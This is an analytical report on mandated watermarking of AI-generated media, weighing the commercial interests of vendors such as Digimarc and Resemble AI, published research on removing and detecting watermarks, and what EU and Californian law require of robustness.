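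Secrecy also makes watermarks harder to test independently. Müller and Debus could add PerTh and three other audio watermarks to the same clips because all four have open implementations. Researchers can test a closed product only through the access its maker allows, so buyers and regulators must rely more on the company's own results. Ahmed's certification programme, with its independent stress tests, could reduce this problem without requiring companies to publish their code.

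Resemble AI's position is less clear than its 2023 release suggests. On 24 June 2026 it launched PerTh Multimodal, which marks audio, video, images and text. Obaid Ahmed wrote that the original audio version had four known weaknesses, including to pitch shifting and filtering, and that the company had changed its training method to fix them. He said the new version was available through the company's API but did not say that it was open source.

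Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to read each other's marks. In the pixel scheme, a company that shares the means of reading its mark also shares the means of forging it. A company can avoid this by keeping the detector on its own servers and letting others submit files. The signpost suggested in the Code works with this arrangement. But anyone checking a file must then send it to an outside company, which can limit or withdraw the service.

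Secrecy would be harder to maintain under McCormack's device proposal, because attackers could study the copies on their own devices even if Digimarc supplied only compiled software. Manufacturers could put the secret parts in protected hardware, but that would be more complicated than the ordinary software update he described and would not help devices already in use that lack such hardware.

NIST could write a public standard without settling this argument. It could specify how often a watermark must survive cropping and how often its detector may raise a false alarm, then allow both open and closed products to qualify. McCormack's ban on open-source technology would exclude free competitors even if they passed the same tests. The ban is the part of his definition that most clearly benefits Digimarc commercially, and he supported it with a single sentence about bad actors.

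### Who gains from a mandate

A law that requires companies to watermark their output creates customers for watermark vendors. McCormack's plan would have put watermarking software on billions of devices, and Ahmed's certification programme would have excluded unvetted products. Both stood to gain from their proposals. That does not make the proposals wrong, but the benefits are large enough to justify asking who would get the business.

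Digimarc's accounts show no surge in demand in the months before the EU rule took effect. The company reported subscription revenue of $3.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, down from $4.6 million a year earlier. Service revenue rose from $3.4 million to $3.6 million, mainly because existing commercial and government customers bought more. The annual value of the company's subscription contracts fell by about 27%, to $11.6 million. One contract worth $3.1 million a year expired and a customer reduced another by $2.6 million, while new and existing contracts added a net $1.5 million.

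The quarter's net loss was $12.1 million, about half of it from one-time costs connected with McCormack's departure. Cash and marketable securities were $8.8 million at the end of June. They had been $28.7 million at the end of 2024 (Digimarc, 2025).

McCormack said in the first-quarter results from Digimarc (2026) that the company was positioned "to benefit from the relentless advance of AI". But the new business that he and his successor, Carreiro, highlighted was outside AI. On the March earnings call, transcribed by MarketBeat (2026), McCormack called the first commercial order for Digimarc's gift-card product a critical milestone. In August, Carreiro pointed to a growing sales pipeline in retail and consumer goods.

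Digimarc therefore did not depend on AI marking laws for its income when McCormack asked for them, or by mid-2026. It still had a strong interest in the business they might bring, because a single AI customer with a contract as large as the one that expired would increase the annual value of its subscriptions by more than a quarter.

Resemble AI uses the law in its marketing. In a post, Obaid Ahmed describes the August deadline and the fines, presents PerTh Multimodal as part of the solution and invites readers to book a demonstration. He also overstates what the rule requires, writing that a single mark would not satisfy it and that the EU's guidance called for metadata, a watermark and a log. The Code makes logging optional and accepts a single technique if it is demonstrably as good. A customer who relied on the post could buy more than the law requires.

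Large AI companies may not buy from the specialists. Google developed its own watermark, SynthID, which OpenAI and Nvidia have since adopted. Meta built its own, and Stability AI and Black Forest Labs turned to an open-source library. An AI company that can use SynthID has less reason to pay Digimarc, Imatag or Steg.AI for the same function. A shared watermark also simplifies detection, because one detector could cover the output of several companies, but a successful attack on it could affect all of them.

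Specialists could still sell to smaller AI companies that lack the staff to build or integrate a watermark. They also have customers whose needs an AI label does not meet, such as agencies tracing leaked photographs, and Resemble AI can sell deepfake detection. Even so, a mandate could greatly increase the number of watermarks in circulation but add much less to the vendors' sales.

The Code's list of signatories gives only limited evidence of where the four firms stand. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 organisations, of which 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section. Resemble AI had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the provider section, while Digimarc, Imatag and Steg.AI did not appear in either.

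Resemble AI has a practical reason to sign because it must comply with Article 50(2) anyway, and signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), companies that supply marking and detection tools may also sign the provider section, although Article 50(2) does not bind them directly. A firm that only sells watermarking software therefore has less to gain by signing, and its absence from the list of signatories is not evidence that it opposes the Code. Digimarc says it contributed to the drafting.

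## Whether removable watermarks defeat the case for a mandate

Researchers have removed many invisible watermarks without visibly damaging the picture. In *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* (2025), the University of Waterloo announced a tool that it said could remove the watermark from any AI-generated image. In tests the tool worked more than half the time, including on watermarks from Google and Meta. That is well short of every image, but someone with access to a public detector could check the results and publish only the pictures on which the tool worked.

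A mandate could still be worthwhile if few people try to remove the marks, or if the content can be identified another way when they do. The vendors mostly respond to the removal research by pointing to other ways of identifying content or by promising stronger marks.

### What the Commission's experts concluded

The European Commission asked independent experts to review marking technology in preparation for the Code of Practice. Fritz (2026) judged current watermarks for pictures and video "moderately robust" in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*. He wrote that they survive simple edits and make it harder to pass off AI content as human work, but that heavier manipulation can break them. He thinks formal security guarantees are unlikely and expects a continuing arms race between people who design watermarks and people who remove them.

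Fritz also considered the companies that have sold watermarks for 25 years or more. He wrote that their products lack the robustness required, but also that no large study had included them, so nobody could determine exactly how useful they are. The second point weakens the first, because without such tests, these watermarks have not been shown to be either robust enough or inadequate.

Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of audio watermarks in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*. They write that developers can make a watermark withstand accidental damage and common low-effort attempts to remove it, but that deliberate tampering remains an open challenge. They cite two evaluations from 2025 in which researchers removed both older and newer kinds of audio watermark. They describe the signal-processing technology behind Digimarc's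 audio watermark as mature, but say that commercial products are hard to compare because companies often keep the details private and there are no shared benchmarks.

### Combining watermarks with metadata

McCormack proposes combining layers of protection because any single layer has weaknesses. He told the senators that using watermarks and metadata together was like adding an alarm system and a guard dog to a house with a bolted steel door. The Code of Practice requires both layers for most content, and Fritz recommends both.

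Combining metadata with a watermark works well against accidental loss. Suppose that sharing strips the metadata from 90% of AI-generated pictures and destroys the watermark in 5%. If the two losses are unrelated, only 4.5% of the pictures lose both. The combination works much less well against someone who wants to hide where a picture came from. Anyone can delete metadata, so the picture is about as easy to disguise as it would be with a watermark alone.

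The Code's optional third layer is a log or fingerprint of each output. The company keeps this record on its own servers, so anyone trying to defeat it would have to change the content so much that it no longer matched. Serra and colleagues report that audio fingerprints can recognise a recording after compression, background noise and moderate changes of speed. But the experts they consulted disagreed about whether such a system could ever handle the hundreds of billions of synthetic recordings they expect. Fritz doubts that logging is feasible at all for images and video.

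Serra and colleagues suggest using fingerprints to register genuine recordings, such as parliamentary debates. An investigator would compare a suspicious clip with the official recording, as with Zohaib Ahmed's proposed database of election audio, so removing a watermark would not matter. This would not help with a fake of a private conversation, because there would be no official recording.

Combining watermarks with signed records can also help against forgery. If someone copies an AI company's watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it, a signed record from the camera could show that the photograph is real. The photographer would need a camera that signs its pictures and a copy of the file with the record intact.

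McCormack acknowledged that watermarks don't help with generators that never add them, so investigators have to fall back on deepfake detection. According to Fritz, many detectors are 80% to 99% accurate on material similar to their training data but do worse when a new generator appears. Serra and colleagues describe music detectors that were over 99% accurate on output from familiar software and failed completely on output from some unfamiliar software.

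A person who sets out to deceive can remove a watermark or use a generator that adds none. A watermark that nobody could remove would block only the first option. The removal research therefore weakens the case for a mandate less than it might seem to, since the people most likely to remove a mark already had another way to avoid it.

### Claims of stronger watermarks

A vendor can also reply that its own watermark is too strong to remove. Resemble AI's *Imperceptible neural watermarking*, an undated product page, advertises a watermark that "survives any attacks short of file destruction". The page also lists a detection accuracy of about 100% on clean and compressed audio.

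The first claim is hard to reconcile with the four weaknesses that Obaid Ahmed acknowledged in the original PerTh in July 2026, since pitch shifting and filtering are far milder than destroying a file. The product page may describe the version that Resemble AI released in June, which he said had fixed those weaknesses. But he put detection of the new mark at "close to 99.9%", so even by the company's own figure, detection sometimes fails.

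Obaid Ahmed did not say which files the company tested, how it altered them or whether anyone had tried to remove the mark. He also gave no false positive rate. A detector could find 99.9% of marks after ordinary compression and far fewer after a deliberate attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the mark resists removal.

He offered a mark that "stays put" as the answer to two objections. The first is that watermarks are easy to strip. The second, from the research institute RAND, is that provenance schemes cannot succeed alone if they need the whole internet to cooperate. Such a mark addresses the first objection if it is as durable as he says. It does not address RAND's, because AI companies still have to embed the mark and somebody still has to look for it.

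Buyers need results from testers who do not work for the company. Müller and Debus's experiment with PerTh did not test how hard the mark is to remove, and Müller works for Resemble AI. Serra and colleagues assessed two other open-source watermarks in detail. Neither study can confirm the 99.9% figure. The certification programme that Zohaib Ahmed proposed to the Senate would produce the evidence that his company's claims lack.

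In NYU's profile of Steg.AI, the writer makes an equally strong claim, that the company's watermark "cannot be removed or cropped out" and that software can still read it in a photograph of the original image. Wengrowski himself said that customers need technology that can tell them where something came from "with complete accuracy". He was describing what customers want, not responding to the research on removing watermarks. The profile contains no test results.

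### Detecting the removal itself

A different reply is that removing a watermark leaves traces of its own. In *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, Evennou and Kijak (2026) propose that a platform check each image for a watermark and, if it finds none, for signs that somebody removed one. Gautier Evennou works at Imatag and at IRISA, a French computer science laboratory where Ewa Kijak also works.

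One experiment tested four removal methods on 5,000 photographs from a public collection, each marked with two publicly available watermarks, VideoSeal and TrustMark. Between 79% and 100% of the watermarks became unreadable, depending on the method and the watermark. Neither watermark is Imatag's product, so the experiment does not show how well Imatag's watermark resists removal.

Evennou and Kijak trained a detector to distinguish the altered pictures from untouched ones, both watermarked and unwatermarked. The table shows how many altered pictures it caught at two false positive rates, with ranges covering the two watermarks.

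| Removal method | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest to detect | 67.5–68.8% | 25.3–25.4% |
| Two intermediate methods | 86.5–89.9% | 34.2–42.7% |
| Easiest to detect | 99.8% | 80.1–81.5% |

They describe the results at the stricter setting as state of the art, but also say there was no comparable detector to measure theirs against. At that setting, their detector missed most of the pictures altered by three of the four methods.

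Suppose a platform receives one million images, of which 1,000 have had a watermark removed. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector would catch between 675 and 998 of the altered images but would also wrongly flag about 10,000 others. At best, one flagged image in eleven would be altered. At a 0.1% rate, false alarms would fall to about 1,000, but the detector would catch only 253 to 815 of the altered images, which would make up between a fifth and just under half of all flagged images.

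Evennou and Kijak accept that these error rates are too high for the detector to judge every upload automatically. They suggest using it to choose images for human review or to check a small number of prominent accounts.

The detector did worse on removal methods it was not trained on. Given one altered and one untouched picture, it picked the altered one more than 99% of the time, on average, when it had been trained on the removal method. When Evennou and Kijak left the hardest method to detect out of the training, this fell to 77%, where guessing would give 50%. They argue that the most effective removal methods tend to leave the clearest traces. The results for VideoSeal fit that pattern, but those for TrustMark do not, because the method that was hardest to detect was also the most effective against TrustMark, making 98% of the marks unreadable.

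Some other results are more encouraging. Compressing, blurring or resizing the altered pictures barely affected the detector. It also flagged only one of 1,000 ordinary AI-generated images, so it was not simply recognising AI output. However, Evennou and Kijak tested small images, with watermarks that software adds after a picture is finished, and they warn that attackers with access to the detector could learn to evade it.

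A more reliable version of Evennou and Kijak's detector would be most useful if the law punished watermark removal. Serra and colleagues recommend an explicit ban on tampering with the marks on AI-generated audio, modelled on copyright law. Fritz notes that such a ban would be hard to enforce on images, because an image without a watermark looks the same whether somebody removed the mark or nobody ever added one. The detector offers a way to tell the difference, but it raises so many false alarms that its results could justify only an investigation, not an accusation. Compression software can also destroy a watermark by accident, so a fair ban would have to cover only deliberate removal.

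Even a correct finding that a watermark was removed would not prove that AI made the picture, because photographers and agencies also watermark genuine images. It would show that somebody had interfered with the picture, but investigators would still have to find out what information the missing watermark contained.

Desoubeaux is not an author of the paper, and his remarks in Imatag's 2025 and 2026 announcements concern the integrity and origin of images, not the research on removal. Resemble AI, one of his competitors, says on its product page that it uses VideoSeal for images and video. The four methods in the paper made between 83% and 100% of the VideoSeal marks unreadable without destroying the pictures. If Resemble AI meant its claim about surviving any attack to cover pictures, the claim is wrong for the version of VideoSeal tested.

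### Older designs with secret keys

Watermark designers could also return to methods that predate neural networks. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares VideoSeal and TrustMark with Broken-Arrows, a 2008 design that relies on a secret key. Gesny and Giboulot, who work at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, marked 200 photographs at equal strength, changing a typical pixel by about two levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. They set every detector to raise one false alarm in a million images.

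In the first test, the attacker had full knowledge of each system, including the secret key of Broken-Arrows, the older design. The attacker could then defeat the neural watermarks with changes of only about a quarter of a brightness level per pixel, but needed changes about ten times as large to defeat Broken-Arrows every time. In another test, the attacker could only submit images to a detector and receive a yes or no. Defeating Broken-Arrows then required altering the image more than five times as much as defeating the neural watermarks.

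The second test matters for mandates because the Code of Practice and California's law require free detectors, which attackers can also use to check their progress. A company can limit each user's queries, but a determined attacker may open several accounts.

When attackers had no access to the real detector but could use a substitute to guide them, Broken-Arrows was the most secure watermark as long as they kept damage to the image small. VideoSeal was more secure when they accepted more damage. When attackers had no feedback, all three watermarks held up well, and VideoSeal was slightly ahead. Removing any of them took changes of at least eight brightness levels, around the limit Fritz suggests for acceptable image quality.

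Gesny and Giboulot did not test cropping or rotation, both of which the Code expects marks to survive. They tested only whether a detector could tell that a mark was present. Detecting a mark is enough for Article 50(2), but not for the more detailed record that California requires or for an agency tracing a leaked photograph. The neural systems can carry such information, and their designers optimised them to do so.

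Older designs can also be weaker against ordinary editing. Serra and colleagues cite an audio test in which common edits raised the share of data read incorrectly from about 3% to 14% for a traditional watermark. A neural watermark had an error rate of about 0.5% under similar conditions. Developers can train a neural watermark on the edits they expect, which is harder with a hand-designed one.

The comparison partly supports companies that have worked with older methods, but it does not show that their products are secure. Digimarc's audio watermark uses a traditional technique different from Broken-Arrows. Desoubeaux is one of three people named on a 2018 patent that Gesny and Giboulot cite as an example of a watermark that can only be detected as present or absent. The patent shows that he has worked on the kind of watermark they favour, but not how well Imatag's current product would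 perform in their tests.

### Which kind of robustness the law requires

A watermark that survives a social network's compression may still fail against someone trying to remove it. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, call resistance to the first honest robustness and resistance to the second adversarial robustness. They looked for both in 49 policy documents from the United States and the EU, from January 2022 to January 2025. Forty-three were bills or laws, including AB 3211, the California bill that McCormack supported. They found several mismatches between what policymakers wrote and what the technology can do, and concluded that no technical tool alone could solve the problem of malicious AI content.

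Much of the practical benefit of a mandate comes from honest robustness, meaning that a watermark survives handling by people who aren't trying to remove it. Someone may share an AI-generated picture of a flooded street as a joke, and thousands of others may repost it believing it is real. None of them has tried to hide its origin, so a watermark that survives reposting would let the social network label every copy. Serra and colleagues recall that the traditional aim of watermarking was to "Keep Honest People Honest", and add that it has usually offered only moderate security, not the strong guarantees of cryptography.

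A mandate that works in these cases can make other cases worse if people come to trust any picture without a label. Fritz and McCormack both warn that a false sense of security could do more harm than good. Platforms could reduce this risk by telling users that a missing label does not mean a picture is real.

Article 50(2) does not specify what marks must be robust against. In both of the Commission's expert studies, robustness covers deliberate attacks as well as ordinary processing. Under the Code of Practice, marks should withstand everyday changes, but companies need only assess deliberate attacks. California's law puts more weight on deliberate removal but, like Article 50(2), requires only what is technically feasible.

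Both laws therefore require a mark to survive normal sharing where current technology can generally achieve this, and to resist removal as well as current technology allows. Neither requires a mark that nobody can remove. Once researchers have extended comparisons like Gesny and Giboulot's to commercial products and to edits such as cropping, regulators could use them to decide when a company's watermark has fallen behind what is feasible.
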